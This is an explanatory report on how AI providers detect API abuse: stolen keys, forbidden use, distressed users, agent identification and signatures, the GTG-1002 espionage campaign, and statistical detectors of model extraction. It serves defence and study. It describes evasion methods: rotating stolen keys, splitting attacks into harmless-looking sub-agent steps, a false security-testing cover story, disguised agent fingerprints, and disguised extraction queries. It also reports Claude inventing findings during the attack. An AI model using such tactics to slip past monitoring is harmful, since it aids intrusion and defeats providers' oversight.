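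Theft is harder to notice on an account that is always busy. A thief stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, through a researcher's web application. A flaw in the application had silently turned off its login check. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the thief used the key for three weeks. METR said it missed the theft because it was used to heavy usage. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was probably no unexpected bill to reveal the theft.

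A careful thief can create the same difficulty on purpose. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its traffic blended with the owners' traffic. Suppose a thief needs 10,000 requests a day and has 50 keys that normally carry 2,000 each. If the thief spreads the requests evenly, each owner's traffic rises by only 10%, which is well within the ordinary variation of most businesses.

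The provider then has to look at the content of the requests. If an accounting firm's API key is suddenly used for requests about breaking into websites, the provider should telephone the firm, even if there are only a few such requests. This works less well if the key belongs to a security company, or to a reseller whose customers ask about all kinds of subjects.

The account owner is a victim here, so the first job is to limit the damage. Okta, a company that sells login software, says that some AI providers automatically log affected users out and remove their stored payment cards.

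### Steady use for a forbidden purpose

Some accounts have been used for the same forbidden purpose since the first day, so their pattern of use never changes. Their requests look like ordinary office work, and the provider has to find out what the work is for.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents, which are all routine purchasing tasks. The manager also asked Claude to write briefings for a director, and the briefings explicitly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. A person who read the briefings would have understood the purpose of the account's other requests, but a classifier that scored the supplier searches one by one would have found little evidence of it.

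In another case, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to write daily material for a radio station. Most of it looked like the work of a local journalist, but Anthropic concluded that the user was working for a Russian state influence operation. Anthropic first identified the network through a tip from outside researchers, who had been investigating the station and its backers. An account's traffic doesn't show who paid for a radio station, so outside information was more useful here than a better classifier would have been.

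An exchange classifier can still provide the first clue. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. A provider that used its classifier only as a filter would have stopped there, but the application named a military research institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

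The scientists may have had peaceful aims, since similar research can lead to vaccines. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. A common difficulty with steady forbidden use is that even a complete history may show what somebody is doing but not why.

Blocking can also move a user's work to other models. A researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weaker Claude models over several weeks, because the classifiers on its stronger models blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave only limited help, which is a benefit of the blocking. But a lack of suspicious activity on the best-protected model is little evidence of what the same person is doing on another.

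### People in distress

Some of the most unusual conversations come from people who need help. A user may describe a plan for suicide, come to believe that the model is sending secret messages, or talk to it for most of the day and stop seeing friends. None of this is abuse, and a provider that closes the account could cut the user off when they most need help.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed roughly 800 million weekly users that autumn, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. These figures are rough, because OpenAI warned that such rare conversations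 are difficult to detect and measure.

A classifier can look for signs of a crisis the same way it looks for weapons, by scoring the latest message along with the conversation before it. Many harmless conversations will look similar, such as those of a novelist writing a suicide scene or a nurse asking about overdoses. With the error rates of the earlier example (80% of true cases caught, 2% of everyone else flagged) and a prevalence of 0.15%, only about one in 18 flagged people would be in a suicidal crisis.

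The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. A sign of distress that also flags novelists would be a terrible basis for suspending accounts, but it is a reasonable basis for a gentler reply that asks how the person is and mentions a helpline, because a novelist loses very little by receiving it. The right response to people in distress is usually one that does little harm when sent by mistake.

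Growing dependence is harder to identify because no single message shows it. The provider would have to look at the account's history for longer sessions, later hours and a narrowing range of subjects. Someone practising Spanish for three hours every evening might produce much the same record as someone who has withdrawn from other people. The two differ mostly in their lives outside the conversation, which the provider knows about only from what they choose to mention.

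In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional relationships with users. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or signs of addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or another designated person. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

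The reminder needs only a clock, and it treats the language student and the lonely user the same way. Assessing everyone's emotions requires a detector that will often be wrong and gives the company a sensitive record of its users' mental health. Bringing in a human is the most useful measure for someone in danger, but with only one true case in 18, staff would spend most of their time on people who were fine.

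The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies were preparing to turn off such agents. A company doesn't have to monitor a service it has withdrawn, but users who had come to depend on one of those agents would still lose it.

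## Why calls from software are harder to judge than messages from people

A provider can judge a person's account partly by what one person could plausibly do. People type slowly, sleep at night and read an answer before they reply to it. Software does none of this, and many people in security conclude that its traffic is harder to monitor. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Speed, high volume and round-the-clock activity suggest abuse in traffic from people, but they are normal for software.
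2. An agent uses its owner's credentials, so the account does not show who composed the request.
3. Software splits a task into calls that each look harmless.
4. Intermediaries merge many end users into one stream.

If these premises are true, a provider learns less about abuse from a call sent by software than from a message typed by a person. I think this conclusion is right for agents, but some of the premises need qualifying.

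### Speed, volume and working hours

A person who types 40 words a minute needs a minute and a half to write a 60-word message. If an account in a chat application sends one such message every second all night, either its owner or somebody else has automated it, and both cases are worth investigating.

All-night activity is much weaker evidence of abuse on an account that runs software than on one where a person types. Suppose that 0.5% of accounts of each kind are abusive. If half of the abusive accounts where people type and 5% of the honest ones are active all night, such activity raises the probability of abuse from 0.5% to almost 5%. If the figures for accounts that run software are 95% and 90%, it raises the probability only to 0.53%.

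So calls from software are harder to judge than messages from people by speed and volume alone, but a change in volume can still be informative. The Mexican startup with the stolen key was presumably using software before the theft too, and the jump in its charges was obvious.

### Who composed the request

Agents on office computers act with all the privileges of the employee who runs them (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). Some users also give their agents their own logins. The US standards agency NIST identified such oversharing of credentials as an emerging problem, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

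Suppose a provider receives a request from a developer's account for instructions on listing every machine on her company's network. If it came through a chat window, the provider has to decide whether she or someone using her stolen account wrote it, and why. If her agent sent it, she may have asked for the list, the model may have generated the request as a step in another task, or the agent may have followed hidden instructions that an attacker placed on a web page. In each case, the provider can use the account to find out whom to contact, but not to determine where the request originated.

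The provider can sometimes work this out from the session's history, which normally starts with the developer's instruction. But some agents delegate work to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own histories. A sub-agent's history may start with an instruction that another model wrote.

### Small steps in a larger task

People also split up forbidden tasks, as the Iranian operator who built surveillance malware did. But agents doing legitimate work split up everything, even the repair of one failing test, so a provider can't treat small steps as a sign of evasion.

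Sub-agents make calls even harder to judge because each may receive only the information it needs for its own step. For example, a main agent might tell a sub-agent to check which of 200 passwords work on a server. The sub-agent's history may not show who owns the server or where the passwords came from, so even a classifier that reads all of it would lack the facts needed to judge the request.

However, a task split into steps can be easier to recognize when software sends them. An agent often sends ten steps from one account within an hour, while a person might spread them over ten weeks. A provider that groups calls by account and time therefore has a decent chance of seeing the whole task, unless the operator spreads the work over many accounts.

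### Many users in one stream

Canale and Soulis list several routes from an agent to a model. Aggregators such as OpenRouter sell access to hundreds of models through one API. Gateways pass on a company's requests, and relays offer a provider's API under a different web address. In most agents, a single setting changes the route.

Merging users' traffic hides changes in their individual behaviour. Suppose a customer who usually sends 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 50, suddenly sends 10,000. On the customer's own account, this is 198 standard deviations above normal. If the requests go through a shared gateway whose daily total has a standard deviation of 50,000, the extra traffic is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

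Targeting the response to abuse is also harder when one assistant acts for several people. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) describes an example from Cloudflare, which protects websites. A personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

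Calls from software are harder to judge than messages from people because of the intermediary between the user and the model. The homework app whose users all share a single key causes the same difficulty, although people type its questions. Safety identifiers, which tell an app's users apart, solve much of the problem, but a reseller that wants to hide its customers has no reason to supply accurate identifiers.

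### "Software is more regular than people"

This is a good objection, because a detector works best when normal behaviour varies little, and programs vary much less than people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI agents with 56 students on a test website and found that the students' typing speeds varied far more than those of any agent.

The objection holds for fixed scripts. The shop that classifies its reviews every night uses the same template at the same time from the same server. If its key were used to ask about breaking into databases, a very simple program could detect the change, whereas a person who changed the subject that abruptly might just be curious.

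Agents are different because they combine a model with a fixed program, and the fixed program behaves regularly. Skyvern, one of the agents in the test, enters any long text by inserting most of it at once and then typing the last 20 characters key by key, which no person would do.

The model's part in an agent's behaviour varies with the task, which is why the loops in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions differed so much in length. Even the way an agent enters text can change on request. When the researchers told the agents to type with keystrokes, Claude for Chrome switched from filling in the text box directly to typing. Replacing the model or adding a tool can also change how an agent behaves.

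Someone who wants to misuse an agent changes its task, which affects the variable part of its behaviour but may leave the regular part unchanged. The agent fills in forms the same way whether it is buying shoes with its owner's card or a stolen one. Regular behaviour therefore makes it easier to recognise the software than the abuse.

### Telling people from programs

Recognising the software is still useful, because the provider can then choose the right baseline. The available evidence differs in what it proves.

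| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | That no person typed the request | Whether a slow caller is a person |
| Client and connection fingerprints | That the caller resembles known software | Whether other software is imitating it |
| Declared identity | What the caller claims to be | Whether the claim is true |
| Signed identity | That the holder of a particular key signed the request | Who runs the agent, and for what purpose |
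| Signed authorisation | That a known person or company approved an action | Whether the action is harmful |

Wang and colleagues tested timing and fingerprints together. Each agent completed 1,000 runs of three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum). The website recorded typing, scrolling, mouse movements and a browser fingerprint, which includes details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell whether each visit came from a person or an agent, and which agent it was.

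They scored it with the F1-score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall (the true positive rate). This score is high only if both are high. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, with a precision of 17% and a recall of 80%, would score about 0.28.

Browser fingerprints alone scored 0.82. Three of the agents were hard to tell apart partly because they produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac. Behaviour alone scored 0.9994. One agent, Browser Use, averaged 5 milliseconds between keystrokes, and three others pasted their text. In a separate comparison, Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected only one of the seven agents.

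The near-perfect score comes from agents that mostly weren't trying to type like people, and the classifier had already trained on all seven. A developer could add random pauses to imitate human typing. Programs that call a model through its API also produce no keystrokes, so the provider has only the times of whole requests. If a new request arrives a fifth of a second after a long answer, the provider can tell that nobody read the answer first. It can't tell either way if the request arrives a minute later, because a program can wait.

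Some developers already disguise their agents' fingerprints. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examined six web agents and found mechanisms for avoiding detection in all the open-source ones. The documentation for two of the agents advertises their ability to get past bot detection. But a disguise can contain mistakes. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, when Mac users press Cmd+V. The false report may not have been a deliberate disguise, but a contradiction like this is good evidence that the reported details are wrong.

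Canale and Soulis give a more general reason why behaviour alone can't show whether a program is an AI agent. For every agent, one can imagine a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't an AI model. Both hold a connection open and run commands. In a small test on one Windows computer, two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checked which service the program was contacting, flagged none of the twins and found all 12 artificial agents in most runs. It would miss an agent whose traffic went through a relay it didn't recognise.

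### AgentPrint: recognising an agent from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of messages, but not the size, direction or timing of the packets that carry them. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, which uses this information to identify the agent somebody is using. The assumed observer is a person on the same Wi-Fi network, or an internet provider, who can watch the traffic but can't decrypt or change it.

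Agents leave recognisable patterns because they use different tools. An agent that makes images sends a short description, pauses while it generates the picture, and then sends a large burst of data. A text conversation produces a more even flow of data.

The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customised with their own instructions and tools. For each one, they wrote 150 prompts designed to make it use its special abilities, and they used an automated browser to send them. After removing uninformative conversations, they had 7,311 recordings.

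AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal periods. For each period, it counts the packets and bytes travelling in each direction, which gives 7,200 numbers per recording. A neural network then learns which patterns belong to which agent.

Of the four settings, AgentPrint did best when the user was always talking to one of the 50 agents and the observer saw both the traffic between the user and ChatGPT and the traffic to other websites that the conversation triggered. In this setting, its F1-score averaged 0.866 over the 50 agents, and its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 2% for random guessing. When the observer saw only the traffic between the user and ChatGPT, the F1-score was 0.824. Adding agents from outside the 50 lowered the two F1-scores to 0.848 and 0.812.

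These scores are high enough to worry anyone who assumed that encryption kept their use of an agent private, but real traffic would probably be harder to analyze. The test with unfamiliar agents used only 428 recordings and 166 GPTs, out of about 755,000 that existed in October 2024. The researchers also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online.

AgentPrint doesn't distinguish people from programs. An automated browser played the user in every recording, so none of the training traffic came from people. The model's provider would also learn nothing new from the technique, since OpenAI already knows which GPT a customer has opened. It would be more useful to an employer who wants to know which agents are running on the office network, or to an eavesdropper. In a study of 49 people, three guesses based on a person's preferred agents included the right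 job group, out of 12, 69% of the time. Three random guesses would include it about 25% of the time if the groups were equally common.

### Declared and signed identity

The simplest way to identify a caller is to read its user-agent string, a short text in which web software normally names itself. But *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) notes that any program can claim to be Google's crawler or an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon's main complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity is that Perplexity's agent, Comet, presents itself as Chrome. The outside coding tools that Anthropic blocked had also presented themselves as Claude Code. A user-agent string helps a provider recognise honest callers, and a false one can be evidence of bad faith, but only after something else has shown that it is false.

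A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs part of each request with the private key and includes the address. The receiving server fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

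A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the part of the request it covers. Meunier and Major add that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A dishonest operator can abandon one address and set up another.

The signature also may not cover the prompt, which is the part of a request that matters most to an AI provider. At a minimum, it covers the name of the site and the address of the key. The prompt travels in the body of the request, which the signature protects only if the agent adds a digest of the body. Without one, somebody who intercepted a signed request could attach the signature to a different prompt for the same provider. This would work until the signature expired, and the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

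Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major say that a server learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. A provider that treated unsigned calls as suspicious would flag most of its customers.

### Agent-identity standards in 2026

Web Bot Auth is the most advanced of these efforts, but it isn't finished. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group early in 2026. By September the group had replaced the individual proposal from Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, with its own draft.

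Google signs only some requests from some of its agents, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. For now, Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and user-agent strings.

A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a file in which an agent's operator states its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A provider could then compare a new agent's traffic with what its operator declared, instead of waiting weeks to build up a baseline. However, an abuser could declare a high rate, because the operator writes the file.

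Proving that somebody authorised the agent is a separate and less developed task. In June the identity company Proof released x401, a protocol that lets a website request evidence from an agent of whom it represents and what they have allowed it to do. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that Proof planned to submit it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. In November, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation, which would let a website hold one user of a shared agent responsible without always learning the user's name. In the example of Ezra, the bank could then block one client and keep serving the other three.

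Governments are at an earlier stage. NIST published a concept paper in February and received about 650 responses. Later in the year, its identity lead told a conference that the agency was still looking for baseline requirements, including how to distinguish agents from people. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reported that China has gone further on paper, with a national standard for connecting agents that includes a single system for managing their identities.

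Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment of governments' existing identity systems by Marie Eichholtzer, a World Bank specialist. She rated them strong at confirming the identity of a person who approves an action, but only partly able to show on whose behalf an agent is acting. The means to confirm that the agent has authority for a particular action remained "to be built". She also recommended giving agents their own temporary credentials, so that they never use a citizen's login. Providers could adopt that idea now by issuing separate keys for agents. This would separate an agent's traffic from its owner's, though the key still wouldn't show who composed each request.

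### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

An attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how these problems combine. Most public information about it comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

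The attackers built a system around Claude Code and ordinary security tools. It worked in stages:

1. A person chose a target and told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security company.
2. Claude divided the job into technical tasks and gave them to sub-agents, which mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses.
3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
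4. Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked and moved through the network. A person authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, and a person approved what to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It bases these figures on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, but doesn't explain how it calculated them. Two examples in its report suggest that the human share was even smaller during some stages. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest human times went with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, people supplied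 roughly 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples.

At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic calls these rates "physically impossible", which is true for a person typing. These rates are good evidence that software was sending the requests, but Claude Code is itself software that sends requests, and its honest users also run several agents at once.

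By the definitions used here, most of the campaign was model-to-model, because Claude wrote the instructions for its sub-agents and chose the next step from their results. The opening instructions and the approvals were human-to-model. Anthropic describes the attack as largely executed without human intervention. That describes the volume of requests better than the decisions, because people picked the targets, invented the cover story and approved each escalation. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes invented findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work. A provider that classified the whole campaign as machine activity might overlook the few messages from people that best revealed its purpose.

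The case most strongly supports the premise about small steps because, according to Anthropic, each sub-agent's task appeared legitimate in isolation. It also shows the limits of knowing who owns an account, since the operators lied about their employer. Anthropic describes no role for intermediaries, so the campaign provides no evidence about them either way.

The sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't say which measurements were involved, but it mentions that Claude received far more data than it wrote, which a provider could measure from metadata. This imbalance fits a system that is reading stolen files, but a law firm that summarises contracts would produce a similar one, so this too would only be a reason to look closer.

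Checking the cover story would have been more useful. A security company testing 30 organisations in several countries at nearly the same time should have permission from each of them. The attackers would have found it much harder to prove they had that permission than to provide a signed identity, which could only have confirmed which software was sending the requests.

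## Statistical tests on a series of requests

A collective anomaly is often visible only in the proportions of a series of requests. Suppose someone wants to copy a model's medical knowledge by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Doing this without the owner's permission is called adversarial distillation, though research papers often use the broader term "model extraction". Doctors and patients ask about rare diseases every day, so a single question about one is ordinary. But if 2% of medical questions normally concern rare diseases, a batch of 1,500 should contain about 30 of them, with a standard deviation of about 5. A batch with 150 such questions would be more than 20 standard deviations above the average.

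A provider could find this by counting, but only if it knew in advance to count questions about rare diseases. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that compare whole series of requests without needing a particular feature to be chosen first.

### Distances between one customer's requests

The best-known early test protected image classifiers, models that sort pictures into classes such as handwritten digits or types of traffic sign. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) relied on the fact that people copying such a model usually had few real pictures. Copiers sent those first and then made artificial variants, changing each picture by a controlled amount to learn where the model's answer changed. The distances between their pictures therefore bunched around a few values, while the distances between an honest customer's pictures roughly followed a bell curve.

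PRADA checks each customer separately:

1. For each new picture, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that the model put in the same class.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are over three standard deviations from the average.
3. It runs the Shapiro-Wilk test on the rest. This gives a number between 0 and 1, and a lower number means a worse fit to a bell curve.
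4. If the number is below a threshold, it raises an alarm.

The test detected both previously published attacks with no false alarms. On the digit classifier, with a threshold of 0.96, it detected one after 120 requests and the other after 5,560. The second took longer to detect because it starts with thousands of random pictures before switching strategy.

The traffic-sign classifier was harder to protect. With the threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms, PRADA missed a new attack that the researchers had designed. A higher threshold caught the attack after 440 requests, but it also raised many false alarms for legitimate use. A simulated self-driving car triggered them by sending a series of similar photographs of each sign as the car approached.

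PRADA also assumes that each attacker uses one account. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who spread requests over enough accounts would avoid detection. An attacker could also stay on one account and add useless requests to restore the bell curve, but the researchers estimated that this would take at least three extra requests for every useful one.

A more basic weakness is that PRADA's signal comes from artificial images. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA was insensitive to attacks that use natural images. Copying a language model resembles those attacks because the attacker can use natural text, which is free and plentiful. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applied PRADA's original method to text and found that it did about as well as chance, flagging 49.0% of attackers' streams and 51.6% of honest ones. SEAT, another detector designed for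 images, flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users.

### Comparing two batches of text

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector compares a window of traffic, from one account or many, with past normal traffic. A sentence encoder, which is a small language model, turns each request into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Requests with similar meanings get similar vectors. For example, "How much ibuprofen can a six-year-old take?" would be close to "What is a child's dose of ibuprofen?" and far from a question about French verbs. The detector can then treat each vector as a point in space and measure how far the window's cloud of points is from a cloud of normal requests.

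The measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) sets out its definition. A function gives each request a score, and its average score can differ between the two kinds of traffic. MMD is the largest such difference among all functions within a limit on how large and how jagged they can be.

Nobody has to try all the functions, because the square of MMD can be calculated from similarities between pairs of requests. The function that measures the similarity of two points is called a kernel, written k. For a batch X of m requests and a batch Y of n requests, the unbiased estimate is

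MMD²(X, Y) = A + B − 2C, where

A = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j,

B = Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j,

C = Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn), summed over every i and j.

A is the average similarity between two different requests in X, and B is the same average for Y. C is the average similarity between a request from X and a request from Y. If both batches come from the same traffic, a request resembles the other batch about as much as its own, so A, B and C are about equal and the total is close to zero. If the batches cover different subjects, C falls and the total rises. The total also rises if one batch covers the same subjects more narrowly, because its requests resemble one another more than they resemble the other batch.

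A small example uses single numbers instead of vectors, with the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). This kernel gives 1 for two identical numbers, 0.61 for numbers 1 apart, and 0.01 for numbers 3 apart. The two batches are X = {0, 1} and Y = {3, 4}. Each batch has one pair of numbers, which are 1 apart, so A and B are both 0.607. The four similarities between the batches are 0.011, 0.0003, 0.135 and 0.011, so C is 0.039. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.079, or about 1.13, which is large because the batches barely overlap.

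Comparing {0, 1} with itself gives about −0.39. A and B are still 0.607, but C now includes the comparisons of 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, which each score 1. C is therefore (1 + 0.607 + 0.607 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.803, so A + B − 2C ≈ 0.607 + 0.607 − 1.607 ≈ −0.39.

The result can be negative, even though a squared distance can't be, because the formula estimates the distance using a sample. The estimate is "unbiased", which means that its errors average out to zero over many samples, so when the true distance is zero, some estimates have to fall below it. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (2014) also gives a biased version, in which A and B include each item's comparison with itself. This version is never negative and would give exactly zero here, but it tends to overstate the distance between two separate batches of the same traffic.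 In the unbiased version, a score below zero means that the detector has found no sign of a difference.

The kernel in the actual detector works the same way on vectors. A setting called the bandwidth determines how close two requests must be to count as similar. Liu, Guo and Dong based it on the median distance between normal requests. They then averaged four kernels with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that bandwidth, so that the result wouldn't depend much on a single bandwidth.

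*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) had already used MMD to compare each user's latest queries with the model's training data. Liu, Guo and Dong compare a window of requests with past normal traffic, and they also test windows that mix an attacker's requests with other people's.

### A threshold from normal traffic alone

The provider needs to know how large a score must be to suggest abnormal traffic. To set this threshold, Liu, Guo and Dong drew 1,000 pairs of batches from past normal requests, calculated the MMD for each pair, and took the 95th percentile of the results. To score a new window, the detector compares it with 20 batches of normal traffic and averages the 20 scores. It flags the window if the average is above the threshold.

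This method needs no examples of attacks, which is an advantage because a provider rarely has a good collection of them and the next attack may look different anyway. However, a flag shows only that the window differs from the reference traffic, not why it differs or which requests are responsible. An investigator could start with the requests that resemble the rest of the window much more than normal traffic, but Liu, Guo and Dong did not test a way to identify them.

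### What the detector caught

The main experiment used 14 pairs of attacking and normal requests from four families of attack. In one family, the attacker sent generated medical questions, and the normal requests were medical questions from real chatbot conversations. In another, the attacker wrapped reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and the normal requests were the same kind of question without the template. The other two families used text from Wikipedia to copy models for tasks such as sorting news stories or judging whether a film review was positive.

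Each window held 1,500 requests, of which 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% came from the attacker. The researchers adapted six other detectors to use the same vectors and to set their thresholds from normal traffic too. The results are averages over the 14 pairs and three runs.

| Detector | What it measures in a window | Normal windows flagged | Flagged at 5% attack share | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
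| MMD | Distance from batches of normal traffic | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | Average distance of requests from the centre of normal traffic | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Pseudo-energy | How poorly requests fit clusters of normal traffic | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| DATE | Average oddness of the wording, scored by a neural network | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | Share of unusually similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
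| CAP | How much of the range of possible requests the window covers | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | Distances between nearest neighbours | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

In windows of 1,500 requests, the MMD detector detected the attack every time the attacker's share was 25% or more. It did so in nearly every window with a 10% share (150 requests) and in slightly more than half of those with a 5% share (75 requests).

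MMD can detect attacks that a detector misses if it scores each request separately and then averages the scores. For example, normal requests may be scattered all around a centre, while attacking requests lie at the same distance from it but all on one side. The average distance is the same for both groups, so a detector that uses only this average cannot distinguish them. MMD can, because the attacking requests are more similar to one another than normal requests are.

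The false positive rate of 0.3% is surprisingly low, since a threshold at the 95th percentile would normally flag about 5% of normal windows. The reason seems to be that the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each window's score is an average of 20, which varies less. With one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%. Averaging is sensible, since it slightly improved detection at a 5% share. But the researchers drew the normal windows repeatedly from the same held-out requests, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate days of traffic would be.

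About 70% of the false alarms from Mahalanobis distance came from four of the 14 pairs, where its results varied widely between runs, so its average understates how well it did on the others. On the pair that used hateful tweets as normal traffic, it raised no false alarms and caught 99.3% of the windows with a 5% attack share, while MMD caught 54.0%. MMD was more dependable across the 14 pairs, but it was not the best on every pair.

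Detection also depends heavily on window size. On five of the pairs, the detector caught 74.4% of windows with a 5% attack share when the windows held 1,500 requests, but only 1.2% when they held 100. The accounting firm that sends 200 requests a day would need seven and a half days to fill the larger window. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but it also raised the false positive rate from zero to 1.6%, which could mean many more alerts for a busy provider.

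The choice of encoder made less difference. Across five encoders, the false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%, and detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%. The calculation is also fast. In a timing test on one pair, the program took about 1.3 seconds per window, including converting the text into vectors.

### Attackers who know about the detector

For one task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, the researchers simulated two attackers who chose requests that looked more like normal traffic. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 78% for one attacker and to 70% for the other. At 10% or more, the detector still caught every window.

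Disguising the attack also made the copies less accurate. The original attack produced a copy that judged 76% of reviews correctly, while both disguised attacks produced copies that judged 67% correctly. Guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so the disguised attacks lost roughly a third of the copy's advantage over guessing.

This result is encouraging for defenders, but it covers only one task and two strategies. Liu, Guo and Dong warn that a stronger attacker might match normal traffic more closely without losing as much. They describe their method as a baseline for monitoring, not a complete defence.

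### Film reviews are not API traffic

The public datasets in the experiment are a more serious reason for caution. In most pairs, all the normal requests came from one dataset, such as film reviews or news stories, and the attacking requests came from somewhere else. On the pair with film reviews from the website IMDB, the detector caught every window with a 5% attack share, but it only had to notice Wikipedia text among film reviews, which differ from it in subject and style. A harmless change of subject, such as a user starting to send recipes, could produce the same result.

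The detector did much worse when the two sources were similar. Two pairs combined Wikipedia-based attacks with questions from datasets that match each question with a Wikipedia passage. On each of these pairs, the detector caught 4% of the windows with a 5% attack share. With a 10% share, it caught 61% on one pair and 51% on the other, compared with at least 99% on each of the remaining 12 pairs.

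The medical pair is probably closest to a provider's situation, because its normal requests came from real chatbot conversations. At a 5% share, the detector caught an average of 46.7% of windows, but the standard deviation between runs was 37 percentage points, so any one provider's detection rate could be far from that average. At a 10% share, the detector caught every window.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same research group, compared two attackers. One took its requests from a fixed pool, 80% of which was real users' prompts. The other started with a few questions and generated the rest from templates and follow-ups. The MMD detector flagged none of the 20 windows of requests from the pool but all 20 windows of generated requests.

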